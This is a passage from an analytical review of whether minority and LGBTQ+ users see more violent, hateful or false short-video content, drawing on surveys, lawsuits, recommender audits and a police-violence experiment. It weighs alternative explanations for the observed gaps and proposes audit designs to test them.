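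Careful wording and a large sample can prevent such problems, but they cannot make people recognise false information reliably. To report a false video correctly, a person has to watch long enough to hear the claim, recognise that it is false and remember it when surveyed. Someone who believes the claim won't report the video as false. People who are deceived most often may therefore report seeing the fewest false videos.

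The opposite error, rejecting true claims, is also common. Suppose people watch 630 videos a week, none of them false, and have a 1% chance of wrongly judging each one to be false. Nearly all of them would misjudge at least one video and could honestly report seeing false information that week. Someone else might see eight false health videos in the same week, believe them all and report none.

Violence is easier to recognise than false information. Most people can tell that they are watching a fight, even if they are unsure whether it is serious or whether it is staged. Recognising a false claim about a vaccine or an election takes knowledge that many viewers do not have. Even Science Feedback's professional fact-checkers, who had time to look claims up, agreed on the label for only 85% of the posts that two of them checked.

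These errors can also create false differences between groups and false trends over time. People who distrust the news media may report seeing more false information than people who trust the media, even if both groups see the same videos. If schools taught children to spot false health claims, more children would report seeing such claims, even if their feeds had not changed.

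## Differences between minority and majority users in surveys

Groups are easier to compare in surveys than in viewing records, because researchers can ask people about their ethnicity or sexuality as well as what they have seen. In Britain, minority adults are more likely than others to recall seeing hate online. Minority teenagers in Britain are slightly more, equally or less likely than others to have seen violence, depending on the group and the year.

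The clearest comparison comes from Ofcom (2026). The regulator commissioned YouGov to poll 4,443 UK adults in February about the hateful content they had encountered online in the past 12 months. Among internet users, 77% had encountered some, and 58% said they saw it every week. The 12-month figure was 85% among minority ethnic adults and 90% among LGBTQ+ adults. The gaps were wider for some kinds of hate about a person's own group.

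| Kind of hate | Group | Share who saw it | Share of others who saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist | Minority ethnic adults | 69% | 57% |
| Homophobic | LGBTQ+ adults | 78% | 47% |
| Transphobic | LGBTQ+ adults | 78% | 50% |
| Sexist | Women | 61% | 53% (men) |

These figures cover hate on all online services, so they don't measure what appears in short-video feeds alone. They also don't measure violence or false information, because a racist insult may contain no threat or factual claim, and a video of a street fight may have nothing to do with hate.

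Among adults outside ethnic minorities, 57% had also seen racist content. Because they far outnumber minority ethnic adults, they made up most of the people who saw it. Asylum seekers were the most common target of hate, and 65% of adults had seen them attacked. The Goldsmiths study of 809 minority young people, reported in Eastern Eye's *Minority youth face racist content online once a week report reveals*, had no majority comparison group, so it could not measure a gap between minority and majority users.

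### Violence seen by Black, White and Asian teenagers

The Youth Endowment Fund's surveys of teenagers in England and Wales give the best comparison for violence. The 2024 figures come from the Fund's *What role does social media play in violence affecting young people?* (2024) and the rest from *The scale of violence affecting children* (2025).

| Group | Saw violence, 2024 | Saw violence, 2025 | Saw talk of harming particular groups, 2025 | Took part in such talk, 2025 |
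|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 77% | 74% | 83% | 42% |
| Mixed | 74% | 73% | 83% | 37% |
| White | 69% | 73% | 82% | 34% |
| Asian | 66% | 57% | 81% | 41% |
| All | 70% | 70% | 82% | 36% |

In 2024, Black teenagers were 8 percentage points more likely than White teenagers to have seen violence on social media. In 2025, the difference was one point. The 2025 survey had 687 Black respondents, so sampling error alone could move their figure by about three points either way. The gap may have narrowed, or it may only appear to have narrowed because the charity changed its weighting and the wording of the question after publishing the 2024 results.

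In both years, Asian teenagers were the least likely to have seen violence, and their gap with White teenagers grew from 3 points to 16 in 2025. One possible reason they see less is that they encounter less violence offline. In 2025, 11% of them said they had been victims of violence in the past year, compared with 18% of all teenagers. The survey's definition of violence includes local incidents, so teenagers with less violence around them would probably see fewer clips. That would not explain why the gap grew so much in a year. The growth again suggests a change in who answered or how the charity weighted the answers.

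In 2024, 29% of Black teenagers who had seen violence said a platform had promoted it to them, for example in a For You feed, compared with 25% of all teenagers who had seen violence. That is about 22% of all Black teenagers and 18% of all teenagers. This is the closest these surveys come to comparing what recommenders showed each group, but it relies on teenagers knowing why a video appeared.

The charity found no significant difference by race in how many teenagers had seen talk about harming particular groups. The question covered every target, including politicians and people who claim benefits, so the result could hide a difference in how many had seen threats against people of their own race. Black and Asian teenagers were more likely than average to have joined such conversations. The charity suggests some may have joined to defend the people under attack.

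The groups that saw less violence did not react less to it. Among teenagers in the 2024 survey who had seen weapons on social media, 35% of Black and 33% of Asian teenagers said it had led them to go out less, compared with 27% of White teenagers. These figures appear to count only those who reported a high impact, because 68% of all teenagers who had seen weapons reported at least some impact. Where teenagers live may explain part of the difference, since those in inner cities were much more likely than those in rural areas to feel less safe after seeing weapons online.

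The group percentages are probably higher than they would be today, because the share of all teenagers who had seen violence fell from 70% in 2025 to 61% in 2026, according to the Youth Endowment Fund's *Violence and social media* (2026).

None of these reports compares exposure by the respondent's religion. Too few non-binary teenagers answered the 2025 survey for the charity to publish their experiences of violence.

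### Few comparisons for false information

Surveys provide much less evidence on false information. In a 2024 poll by KFF, an American health policy research organisation, 66% of TikTok users said they had seen videos with information or advice about weight loss, and 42% said the same about vaccines. KFF did not ask whether the videos were false.

Asking people how often they see false videos could give a misleading comparison between groups. In the poll, Black and Hispanic adults were more likely than others to trust health information on TikTok, so they might report fewer false videos than other people who saw the same ones. Their trust might also be justified, if the videos they watch are more reliable.

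Faverio, Park and Gottfried (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center report *Teens' Experiences on TikTok, Instagram and Snapchat*. They asked the teenagers whether anyone on each app had insulted them, threatened them or spread rumours about them, but not whether they had seen violent or false videos. On TikTok, 18% had experienced at least one of the three, including 5% who had received a physical threat. The report compares these experiences for boys and girls but not for racial groups.

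The only group difference for false information in these surveys is between men and women. According to The Independent's *Women spend more time online than men*, an Ofcom study found that men were more likely than women to have encountered misinformation and hateful content. Women were more likely to have seen posts about body image or unhealthy eating. The difference may not be stable, since men and women were almost equally likely to have seen hate in the February 2026 survey, at 76% and 78%.

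### Whether heavier use explains the gaps

A group whose members watch more videos can report seeing more violent videos even if their feeds are no more violent than anyone else's. Suppose 0.1% of the videos in everyone's feed are violent. The table shows the chance of seeing at least one violent video for a person who watches 60 videos a day and for one who watches 120.

| Recall period | 60 videos a day | 120 videos a day | Gap |
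|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 34% | 57% | 23 points |
| Four weeks | 81% | 97% | 15 points |
| One year | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | almost none |

The gap shrinks over longer survey periods because nearly everyone eventually sees at least one violent video. If people remembered every violent video, heavier use would make almost no difference to a 12-month survey. But if they remembered only one in 20, 67% of lighter users and 89% of heavier users would report seeing one in the past year.

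Some minorities in the United States use TikTok more than White adults do. KFF found that 63% of Hispanic adults and 62% of Black adults used it, compared with 34% of White adults. About 36% of Hispanic adults used it every day, twice the share of adults overall. The difference is smaller among TikTok users, with about 57% of Hispanic users and 41% of all users on the app daily.

A larger share of one group can see violence on an app simply because more of its members use the app. If every TikTok user had a 34% chance of seeing violence there in a week, about 21% of all Black adults would see some, compared with 12% of all White adults, even though Black and White users would be equally likely to see it. Any survey that reports exposure as a share of a whole group, as Ofcom's hate survey does, reflects both how many people use a service and what they see there.

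Racial and ethnic groups also differ in why they use the apps. Faverio and colleagues found that 57% of Black teenagers on TikTok went there for news, compared with 44% of Hispanic and 41% of White teenagers. The Black sample was small (237 users), but chance is unlikely to explain the gap with White teenagers. Teenagers who go to TikTok for news could see more violent footage, since news media received more than half of the views of violent videos in the French protest study.

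However, not all minority groups use social media for news more than white people do. In *How TikTok Shapes Young People's Politics* (Wong, 2026), 79% of Black, 72% of white, 70% of Asian American and Pacific Islander, and 67% of Latino respondents aged 18 to 26 in the United States used social media for political news at least weekly. Latino adults had the highest daily TikTok use in another survey, but young Latino adults had the lowest use of social media for political news in this one.

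None of these surveys reports both app use and exposure to violence or false claims for the same people. Having both would be the simplest way to test whether heavier use explains a gap in exposure between groups. The American surveys measured use but not exposure, and the British ones published exposure by group without showing how much each group used the apps.

Ofcom's figures do allow a rough estimate of how much heavier the use would have to be. If the posts that people remember fall at random among the members of a group, then:

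average remembered posts per person = −ln(1 − share who saw at least one)

"ln" is the natural logarithm. A 57% share corresponds to 0.84 remembered racist posts per person in a year, and a 69% share corresponds to 1.17, or 1.4 times as many. For homophobic posts, 47% corresponds to 0.63 and 78% to 1.51, or 2.4 times as many.

Minority ethnic adults might plausibly spend 40% more time on the services where people see racist posts, but it is much harder to believe that LGBTQ+ adults spend 2.4 times as long online as everyone else. Some people see far more of these posts than others, and if that unevenness were similar in both groups, the difference in use would have to be even larger.

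Two other comparisons suggest that time online is a poor predictor of what people report. In the Ofcom study that The Independent describes, women spent more time online than men but were less likely to report misinformation and hate. In the Youth Endowment Fund's 2026 survey, 17-year-olds spent 4.8 hours a day on social media and 13-year-olds 3.8 hours, but a year earlier almost the same share of each age had seen violence on social media (70% and 69%). Heavier use must increase the number of videos people see, but other differences between groups can easily outweigh this effect in a survey.

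### Whether younger age explains the gaps

Minority ethnic and LGBTQ+ adults in Britain are younger on average than other adults, and young people see more hate. Ofcom found that 90% of adults aged 18 to 24 had encountered hate in the past year, the same share as among LGBTQ+ adults. The published comparison does not adjust for age, so age could explain some of the gap between minorities and others.

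An invented example shows how much difference age could make. Suppose that 18- to 24-year-olds make up 11% of all adults but 30% of minority ethnic adults, and that ethnicity makes no difference among people of the same age. If 90% of 18- to 24-year-olds and 77% of all adults saw hate, then about 75% of older adults and about 80% of minority ethnic adults would have seen it. Age would then account for 3 of the 8 points by which minority ethnic adults exceeded the average in Ofcom's survey.

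Age does not easily explain the whole LGBTQ+ gap. Many LGBTQ+ adults are over 24, so if 18- to 24-year-olds see more hate than any other age group, the LGBTQ+ figure should be below 90% unless something besides age raises it. The figure was 90%, though sampling error could explain a small part of this.

Ofcom's summary gives no age breakdown for homophobic content, so the same argument can't be applied to it. If young people of every sexuality see much more of it than older people do, age could explain more of the 31-point gap between LGBTQ+ adults and others.

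A better test would compare people of the same age. Researchers could do this with the individual responses Ofcom publishes from its twice-yearly tracker survey, if the files record ethnicity and sexuality.

The Youth Endowment Fund's surveys partly avoid the problem of age differences because everyone in them is between 13 and 17, and the share who had seen violence hardly varied with age. The 2025 survey found no clear gap between Black and White teenagers in seeing violence, or between any racial groups in seeing talk of harming others. These results are consistent with age causing much of the gap among adults. But differences in the questions could also explain the different results. The adult survey asked about hate, while the charity asked about violence and about talk of harming any of a long list of groups.

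### Whether minorities see more hostile content about themselves

Members of a minority might also come across more posts that attack their group, even if they spend no more time online than other users. A gay man who follows gay creators may see homophobic replies under their videos, and other users may send him abuse directly.

The figures for men and women fit this idea. Almost equal shares of men and women had seen some kind of hate, so general differences in age, time online or sensitivity are unlikely to explain why women were 8 percentage points more likely to have seen sexist content. The Youth Endowment Fund found a similar pattern among teenagers. Girls and boys were about equally likely to have seen violence (71% and 70%), but 44% of girls and 34% of boys had seen material encouraging violence against women and girls.

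But the same pattern would appear if women were better at noticing sexism. The charity suggests that girls may be more likely to recognise sexist content, particularly when it targets them. For example, a boy may forget a joke about hitting a girlfriend that a girl would remember as a threat.

Black, Mixed and White teenagers were about equally likely to have seen material encouraging violence against women and girls (40% or 41%), but Asian teenagers were less likely to have seen it (34%). They were also less likely to have seen violence in general, so their lower figure may have little to do with how they judge sexism.

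Ofcom could test this further by publishing how often each minority saw hate about other groups. If LGBTQ+ adults also saw much more racism than other people of the same age, heavier use or a broader idea of hate would be a more likely explanation. If they saw more homophobia but no more racism, the cause would probably be either the posts that reached them or their ability to recognise attacks on themselves. To tell those two apart, researchers need to know how different people judge the same post.

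### How groups judge the same post

Sociologists Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed about 500,000 ratings that 16,221 Americans gave to comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Each person rated several comments from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic") and said whether each one should be allowed or removed, or that it depended on the context. Each comment received about five ratings on average.

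The researchers compared people who had rated the same comment, so differences in what each group saw could not affect the result. They also adjusted for age, education and political affiliation. The study therefore directly tests how the groups judge comments, but it doesn't measure how often they see them.

Black respondents rated the same comments 0.30 points more toxic than White respondents did. Lesbian, gay and bisexual (LGB) respondents rated them 0.28 points more toxic than others did. These differences are modest on a four-point scale, a little under a quarter of the standard deviation of all ratings. Hispanic respondents gave ratings only 0.08 points higher than White respondents, and Asian respondents gave slightly lower ones.

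Asian respondents were clearly more likely than White respondents to want comments removed, even though they did not find them more toxic. Women were also more likely than men to want removal (33% compared with 30%) but gave slightly lower toxicity ratings. These percentages cover only comments on which people disagreed. Across all ratings, only 15% favoured removal.

The paper gives conflicting results on whether removal was more common among Black or Asian respondents. Its text reports rates of 35% for Black respondents and 39% for Asian respondents, but its regression table shows a stronger effect for Black respondents. Both the text and the table put these two groups above White respondents.

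A small difference in how people judge posts can produce a large gap in survey results. Suppose two people see the same 100 borderline posts in a year. One has a 1% chance of judging each post hateful, and the other has a 1.5% chance. If both remember every post they judged hateful, the first has a 63% chance of recalling at least one, and the second has a 78% chance. This 15-point gap is larger than the 12-point gap for racist content in Ofcom's survey.

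The 1% and 1.5% are invented, because Chen and Lee's ratings cannot be converted directly into answers to Ofcom's question. The raters were workers from an online job site, not a representative sample. They rated text comments instead of videos, and the dataset deliberately included many comments that people were likely to disagree about, so disagreement should be greater than it would be over a typical set of posts. However, the results combine all kinds of toxic comment, so Black respondents might differ more from White ones over racist comments, and LGB respondents more from others over homophobic ones.

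Differences in judgement can also change what people actually see, because platforms rely on human decisions to moderate posts and to train automated moderation. Chen and Lee simulated this by drawing teams of 20 moderators from their respondents and letting one member decide whether each comment stayed. They then measured how much each group's average toxicity rating fell:

toxicity reduction = (average rating before removal − average rating after removal) ÷ average rating before removal

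As the share of men on the team rose from 10% to 90%, the reduction for women fell from 22.5% to 12%. With teams that matched the US population or one of three other realistic mixes, the reduction for Black users was only 10.6% to 13.5%, the lowest of any racial group. For LGB users it was 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else. LGB users saw the same reduction as everyone else only when LGB people made up about 40% of the team, far more than their share of the population.

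Part of this effect may come from the design of the simulation. With about five ratings per comment, a Black moderator would often be the only Black person who had rated a given comment. That person's opinion would then determine both whether the comment stayed up and its measured toxicity for Black users, so moderators would appear to protect their own group even if all groups had the same standards. Chen and Lee also ran versions in which a model predicted how people would have judged comments they had not rated, and the pattern remained. But they adjusted the predictions to fit the original ratings, so these versions do not fully remove the problem.

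No platform is known to choose moderators in this way, and the simulation leaves out written rules, appeals and automated filters. But it does show how disagreement over what counts as hateful could lead some groups to see more hateful content than others. If a company trained its filters mostly on the judgements of people who found homophobic jokes harmless, those jokes would stay up, and LGBTQ+ users could see more of them and be more likely to call them hateful.

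Differences in memory could widen the gap between what minority and majority users report, even when they agree about a post. Someone may forget an insult aimed at strangers within a day but remember one aimed at their own group for months. Surveys could check for differences in judgement by also asking everyone to rate the same few videos. Researchers would still have to record users' feeds to find out whether minorities' feeds contain more of these videos.

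## Whether the recommender treats minority users differently

Surveys can show that two groups remember seeing different things, but not whether TikTok's recommender treats the groups differently. The most direct claim that it does comes from two lawsuits filed in the United States in 2022, in which Black families alleged that TikTok and other apps sent their children more violent content than they sent to other children.

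### The lawsuits

Brandy and Toney Roberts, a couple from Louisiana, filed the first lawsuit, Roberts v. Meta Platforms, on 20 July 2022. They sued Meta, TikTok, TikTok's parent company ByteDance, and Snap, which owns Snapchat. Their daughter Englyn had died in September 2020, aged 14, after trying to take her own life. Bloomberg (2022) opened its report on the case with the claim that TikTok's algorithm steers more violent videos to minority users than to white users.

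The full allegation appears in Social Media Victims Law Center's *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* (2022). The parents allege that TikTok promoted harmful and violent content to Englyn "in greater numbers" than to white users of similar age, gender and state of residence, and that this content contributed to her death. They make the claim "upon information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that they believe it to be true but do not know it first-hand. The paragraphs that set out the claim include no video counts, viewing records or tests with matched accounts.

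This lack of data is weak evidence against the claim, because the companies alone hold most of the relevant records. American plaintiffs can often begin a case with such an allegation and then demand the other side's documents. The family's lawyers already had leaked internal documents from Meta and expected to find similar ones at TikTok and Snap.

The same law firm filed the second lawsuit in Illinois on 2 August 2022 for Damian Johnson and three children. Social Media Victims Law Center's *Complaint* (2022) alleges that the companies' algorithms send "statistically significant and higher concentrations" of sexual and violent content to women and racial minorities. The lawyers give no figures, although the wording suggests that somebody had calculated them, and they again rely on information and belief. According to a press release from the firm, one of the children had no interest in guns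 or gangs, but Instagram and TikTok often directed him to content about them.

No court appears to have ruled on whether the claims about race are true. Many other families and school districts have sued over harm to young users in general. According to Law360's *In re*, a page that tracks this wider litigation, TikTok settled in January 2026, just before the first test trial. Law360 also reports that TikTok, Meta, Snap and YouTube agreed to settle a Kentucky school district's claims before a trial due to start in June. These settlements did not determine whether Black and white teenagers had different feeds.

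### Three explanations for a difference

The Roberts family's comparison matches users by age, gender and state, but not by what they watched. Even if Englyn did see more violence than similar white girls, there are at least three possible explanations:

- The recommender uses group membership directly. TikTok has a record of a user's race, for example, and the system takes it into account.
- The recommender infers membership from behaviour. It has no record of race, but it treats people who follow certain creators or listen to certain music alike, and many of them belong to the same group.
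- The recommender responds to the same behaviour in the same way for everyone, but more of the videos about some groups are hostile. People who watch videos about their own group then see more hostility.

The family's lawyers describe all three explanations at different points. They allege that the apps select harmful content using "individualized demographic data", which fits the first, and that the apps use information about a person's friends, followers and "cohorts", which fits the second. Elsewhere they come closest to the third, calling the algorithms "content neutral" and giving the example of a system that shows elephants to users who engage with elephants and moonbeams to users who engage with moonbeams.

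The second explanation could hold even if no one at TikTok thought about race. In a hypothetical example, people who follow a Black comedian finish 6% of the violent news clips they are shown, and other users finish 4%. When a new user follows the comedian, the system may predict a rate close to 6% for her, so it scores violent clips higher in her feed before she has watched any. The prediction should fall if she skips them, so this kind of inference would matter most for new users.

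BuzzFeed News' *TikTok's Algorithm Shows Unintentional Racial Bias, Researcher Finds* (2020) describes a small experiment by Marc Faddoul, an AI researcher, that raised the question of whether TikTok sorted its suggestions of accounts to follow by the creators' race. TikTok denied doing so intentionally. The system could produce this pattern unintentionally, without analysing anyone's face, if people who follow one Black creator tend to follow others. The experiment concerned the race of creators, not viewers, and did not measure violence.

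Under the third explanation, a recommender that treats all users the same can still show some of them far more hostile videos. Suppose one person watches videos about gay life, another watches gardening videos, and each topic fills 40% of that person's feed. If 5% of the videos about gay life and 0.1% of the gardening videos are hostile to gay people, hostile videos make up 2% of the first feed and 0.04% of the second. At 630 videos a week, the first person sees about 13 hostile videos a week and the second sees about one a month.

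Some evidence suggests that such videos are available to recommend. Snyder's *Hate Speech Is Easily Amplified On TikTok, Report Finds* describes research by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, which called anti-Black and white supremacist videos "pervasive" on the app after a gunman killed 10 Black people in Buffalo, New York. TikTok bans such material, but people who post it can replace a banned hashtag with a new one.

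For *Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025), Leitner, Morstatter and Dorn collected videos and comments using hashtags common among supporters of transgender people and among their opponents. Trans and nonbinary annotators labelled a sample, and an AI system classified the rest. The researchers found many interactions between people who posted pro-trans videos and those who posted anti-trans ones. They also note that searches for explicit slurs often return nothing, and that many anti-trans posters use euphemisms to avoid moderation. Some hostile videos could therefore remain eligible for the feed.

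These interactions are replies, and a person may reply to an opponent's video because the feed showed it, because a friend sent it or because they went looking for it. The study shows that the two groups interact on TikTok, but not how often a trans viewer who never comments sees anti-trans videos.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different result if researchers change one thing about an account and keep everything else the same.

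| Explanation | What to change | What to keep the same | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | The record of the user's group | All behaviour | The feeds differ |
| Inference from behaviour | Harmless signals linked to the group, such as music or comedians | Reactions to violent videos | More violence of many kinds, including violence unrelated to the group |
| More hostile videos about the group | The topic watched | Watch time and other reactions | More hostile videos about the group, in line with their share of videos on the topic |

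More than one explanation can be true at once. Users' own reactions, such as watching an attack on their group out of alarm, also complicate the comparison. Researchers can hold those reactions constant by using test accounts, which is hard to do when comparing real users.

TikTok's explanations of why it recommended a video are little help. Mosnar and colleagues describe an earlier audit in which many explanations were generic (for example, that the video was popular in the user's country). Others referred to things the account had never done, such as commenting on a similar video.

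### Audits that compared accounts by age or politics

Age is the easiest characteristic to test, because every account has a date of birth. According to Mosnar and colleagues, Kaplan and Sapiezynski compared demographic groups on TikTok's mobile app and found that age had the most influence on videos and advertisements. This does not show that race has little influence. Race is not among the signals that TikTok lists, so researchers cannot set it directly, as they can a date of birth.

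*What do children see on TikTok?* describes a more recent test by KInIT, a Slovak research institute. To find out whether TikTok obeys an EU ban on using minors' profiles to target advertising, the researchers ran pairs of accounts for ten days in December 2025. In each pair, one account had an age of 16 or 17 and the other an age of 20 or 21, with the same gender, location, interests and hours of use.

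*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), the paper on this audit, includes counts for three pairs, and the percentages here come from those counts. "Formal" advertisements exclude promotions by creators.

| Pair | Formal advertisements, minor's account | Formal advertisements, adult's account |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty, female | 3.2% of 651 videos | 0.6% of 1,088 |
| Fitness, male | 0% of 876 | 12.9% of 2,341 |
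| Gaming, female | 0.8% of 868 | 16.4% of 1,271 |
| All three | 1.2% of 2,395 | 11.0% of 4,700 |

Overall, the adult accounts received about nine times the share of formal advertisements, but in the beauty pair the adult account received the smaller share. A study with only that pair would have reached the opposite conclusion. This is a strong reason to use many pairs, especially for violent videos, which are rarer than advertisements.

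The audit of partisan skew before the 2024 US presidential election had far more repetition, with 323 experiments. Researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi started it while Congress was debating whether to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold it, as they describe in *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*. They created hundreds of test accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia, had them watch videos that favoured one party or the other, and recorded what TikTok recommended next.

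The design works because the two groups of accounts get mirror-image treatment. If the recommender handles both parties alike, Republican accounts should see about as many Republican videos as Democratic accounts see Democratic ones. One simple measure of skew is:

skew = Republican share of Republican accounts' feeds − Democratic share of Democratic accounts' feeds

If the shares were 30% and 25%, the skew would be 5 percentage points towards Republicans. The audit found a skew towards right-leaning videos. The researchers ran the audit in three states, so they could also check whether the result depended on local politics.

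The skew alone is not enough to identify its cause. Republican videos might have been more numerous or held viewers' attention for longer, and either way a recommender with no political preference would still show more of them.

### How an audit for race or sexuality would work

In the partisan audit, the researchers counted the same kind of content that the accounts had already shown an interest in. An audit for race has to avoid this. If the "Black" accounts watched videos about police shootings and the "white" accounts watched cooking videos, a difference in how many violent videos they were then shown would show only that the recommender follows interests.

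A better audit could run in five steps:

1. Researchers ask Black and white users of the same age and region to donate their viewing histories. They list the creators, music and subjects that best distinguish the two groups, then remove anything violent, political or related to news.
2. They set up pairs of accounts with the same birth date, location, type of phone and hours of use. One account watches videos from the first group's list and the other from the second group's.
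3. Both accounts scroll through 1,000 videos under the same script and watch every violent video for the same few seconds.
4. Other pairs follow the same procedure, but with both accounts using the same list. These pairs show how much two feeds differ by chance.
5. Coders from several groups label the videos without knowing which account received them.

If the accounts with the first list received more violent videos of every kind, that would be evidence of inference from behaviour. If they received more videos hostile to Black people but no more of other violence, the supply of hostile videos would be the more likely cause. Researchers could test the supply explanation by sampling public videos on the same subjects and checking whether the share that is hostile is about the same as in the feeds.

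The same steps would work for sexuality, with separate lists of creators popular among gay users and among straight users. The researchers would then count homophobic, racist and other violent videos separately.

The audit would need many accounts. Suppose that violent videos make up 1% of the feeds in one group and 1.5% in the other. If every video were an independent draw, about 7,700 videos from each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Eight accounts could supply that many. But videos in the same feed tend to be similar, which raises the number needed:

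videos needed = 7,700 × (1 + (videos per account − 1) × ρ)

ρ is the share of the variation in violence due to differences between accounts. Even if ρ is only 0.01, with 1,000 videos per account the researchers would need about 11 times as many videos, or 85 accounts in each group. The partisan audit was about this large, but most of the audits of harmful videos were much smaller.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes another way to build accounts, in which AI agents play invented people. Each has an age, gender, race, level of education and political outlook, in proportions meant to match the users of Twitter, now X. The researchers set the mix of ages by multiplying each age group's share of the population by its rate of Twitter use, then scaling the results to add up to 100%. An age group with 13.3% of the population and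 a usage rate of 84% therefore supplies 20.8% of the invented people, while a larger group, with 17.1% of the population but a usage rate of 45%, supplies 14.4%.

The researchers draw each invented person's education from census figures for that person's age, gender and race, so the Black and white personas will differ in education too. This is realistic for estimating the total gap between groups, but it would not isolate the effect of race. An AI agent told to act like a 30-year-old Black woman may also rely on stereotypes about what such a woman watches, in which case the audit could measure how the recommender responds to the stereotype.

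Neither design tests whether TikTok uses race directly. Researchers could compare accounts that behave identically but whose profile photos show people of different races. A difference in their feeds would suggest that the system uses something in the photo, but finding none would not rule out other sources of information about race. Checking TikTok's records could be quicker, since they could show whether the recommender has an input for race or for an estimate of it. A court or regulator could demand those records, but outside researchers usually cannot.

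### What users of colour and LGBTQ+ users say about their feeds

Without such audits, most research on race and sexuality relies on what users say about their own feeds. For *Taming TikTok* (2025), Dai, Hajiyeva and colleagues interviewed ten American users of colour aged 19 to 27, six of them Latino, two Asian and two Black.

| What they reported | Number out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Seeing people of colour represented in the feed | 9 |
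| Seeing discriminatory or stereotypical videos | 6 |
| Seeing misinformation, especially about health | 5 |
| Skipping or otherwise disengaging from problem videos | 8 |
| Using "Not interested" or similar features | 7 |
| Reporting problem videos | 3 |

The researchers conclude that users of colour "frequently" encounter discriminatory content and misinformation, but ten interviews cannot show how frequently. The researchers recruited the participants through the social media channels of a programme for students. Even in a random sample, six out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 26% to 88%. They interviewed no white users, who might have reported as much misinformation.

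The interviews are more useful for showing how people respond. Most interviewees skipped problem videos or used "Not interested", and tests with research accounts suggest that using "Not interested" does make a topic appear less often. A few interviewees read the comments or looked for more information instead, which the recommender could count as interest.

*'Filtered Out' but Not Forgotten* (Parfaite, 2024) combined an analysis of Black users' theories about TikTok's For You feed with a survey. The users saw the feed as both a place where Black people were represented and a source of bias. Those who considered race central to their identity tended to find the algorithm both more responsive and more insensitive. Parfaite, a Black woman who often uses and enjoys TikTok, says she does not intend to present the algorithm as inherently racist.

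Studies of LGBTQ+ users report a similar mixture. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (Ungless, Markl and Ross, 2024) summarises research by Simpson and Semaan, whose participants felt that TikTok unfairly censored LGBTQ+ creators. They also felt pigeonholed by being shown videos that fitted a narrow idea of queer identity. If TikTok did pigeonhole them, its recommender was inferring something close to sexuality from their behaviour. That would make the second explanation more plausible, but it would not show that they saw more hostile videos.

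### Removed and suppressed posts

Ungless and colleagues also surveyed 627 British TikTok users who had posted on the app. They asked about posts that TikTok had removed and posts that it had left up but seemed to have suppressed by showing them to few people.

| Ethnic group | People | Reported a removal | Reported suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 511 | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Asian | 45 | 13.3% | 20% |
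| Black | 45 | 11.1% | 20% |
| Mixed or multiple | 21 | 28.6% | 33.3% |

Black and Asian respondents reported removals about as often as white respondents but reported suppression more often. The numbers are small (20% of 45 people is nine). But when the researchers combined the minority groups and adjusted for gender, sexuality and disability, white respondents still had about half the odds of reporting suppression that minority respondents had.

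The difference between the two columns has at least two possible causes. TikTok may have limited the reach of more posts by Black and Asian users. Or these users may have been more likely to blame suppression when a video did badly, perhaps because they had heard other creators complain of it. Creators can see that a post has been removed, but they have to guess at suppression, usually from a low number of views. Comparing view counts for similar videos by different creators would help to separate the two causes.

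The results for sexuality and gender do not show a consistent bias against minorities. Bisexual respondents reported removals more often than straight ones (22% compared with 11.5%), but gay respondents reported them least often (under 5%). Bisexual respondents also posted more on controversial subjects, which could explain why they reported more removals than straight respondents. The odds of reporting a removal were about twice as high for straight men as for straight women and nonbinary people.

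Suppression affects what people post, but it could also change what viewers see. Suppose 1,000 eligible videos are about gay life and 50 are hostile. If TikTok wrongly hid half of the other 950, the hostile share of what viewers interested in the subject see would rise from 5% to about 9.5%, even though nobody had posted more hostile videos.

### What beliefs about an algorithm can show

Some of users' beliefs about the feed are accurate. Nine of the ten participants in Dai and colleagues' study thought that engagement drives recommendations, which agrees with TikTok's description and with the audits. Users can also notice a problem before researchers do, since they watch far more videos than any test account. Their beliefs also affect their behaviour. For example, some creators avoid hashtags they expect TikTok to hide.

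A user sees only their own feed, so a Black viewer who gets five violent videos in an evening cannot know how many a white viewer with the same habits would have got. Beliefs about the algorithm can also come from other people's reports. In Ungless and colleagues' survey, nonbinary respondents were more likely than men to believe that TikTok's algorithm censors posts about social justice, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported losing such posts.

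Creators can be right to suspect that a platform is suppressing their videos even if they can't prove it themselves. Ungless and colleagues cite leaked documents, published by the German news site Netzpolitik in 2019, which showed that TikTok's moderators deliberately suppressed videos featuring disabled people. A creator who suspected this could have pointed to low view counts, but a video can also get few views because it is unpopular.

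## Harm to minority users

A feed that shows everyone the same violent videos could harm some viewers more than others. A Black viewer who watches police kill a Black man may start to fear the same treatment, while a white viewer may be upset by the video but feel in no danger. Most of the research concerns Black Americans and covers either footage of police violence or online racism in general. Very little of it examines short-video apps separately.

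If people who see more racist videos are also more depressed, the videos may have caused the depression. But depressed people may also spend longer online or notice hostile posts more, and someone who faces racism at school may be depressed because of it and also see more racism online. One-off surveys do little to rule out these alternatives, while random assignment rules out both. Studies of sudden public events, such as a police killing in the person's state, rule out the first alternative, because the person's mood didn't cause the event. Daily diaries rule out lasting differences between people, such as which school they attend.

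### An experiment with images of police violence

*Bearing Witness to Police Brutality Affects Psychological and Cardiovascular Responses* (Gallegos, Ferguson and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment run in 2015 and 2016 with 77 Black and 89 White Americans, nearly all of them students. Participants were randomly assigned to see slides about either five cases in which police had killed or assaulted unarmed Black people, or five in which Black people had died or been hurt in car accidents caused by another driver. Each slide combined photos with a short description and stayed on screen for a minute. Participants then prepared and gave a filmed speech about the cases while sensors recorded their heart activity.

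Participants rated the two sets of cases as equally unfair, so a difference in their reactions is more likely to come from the police violence than from seeing Black people suffer unjustly.

The police images raised heart rate and other signs of the "fight or flight" response in both racial groups. Only Black participants showed a drop in the nerve activity that calms the heart, and only they became more worried that police would brutalise them personally.

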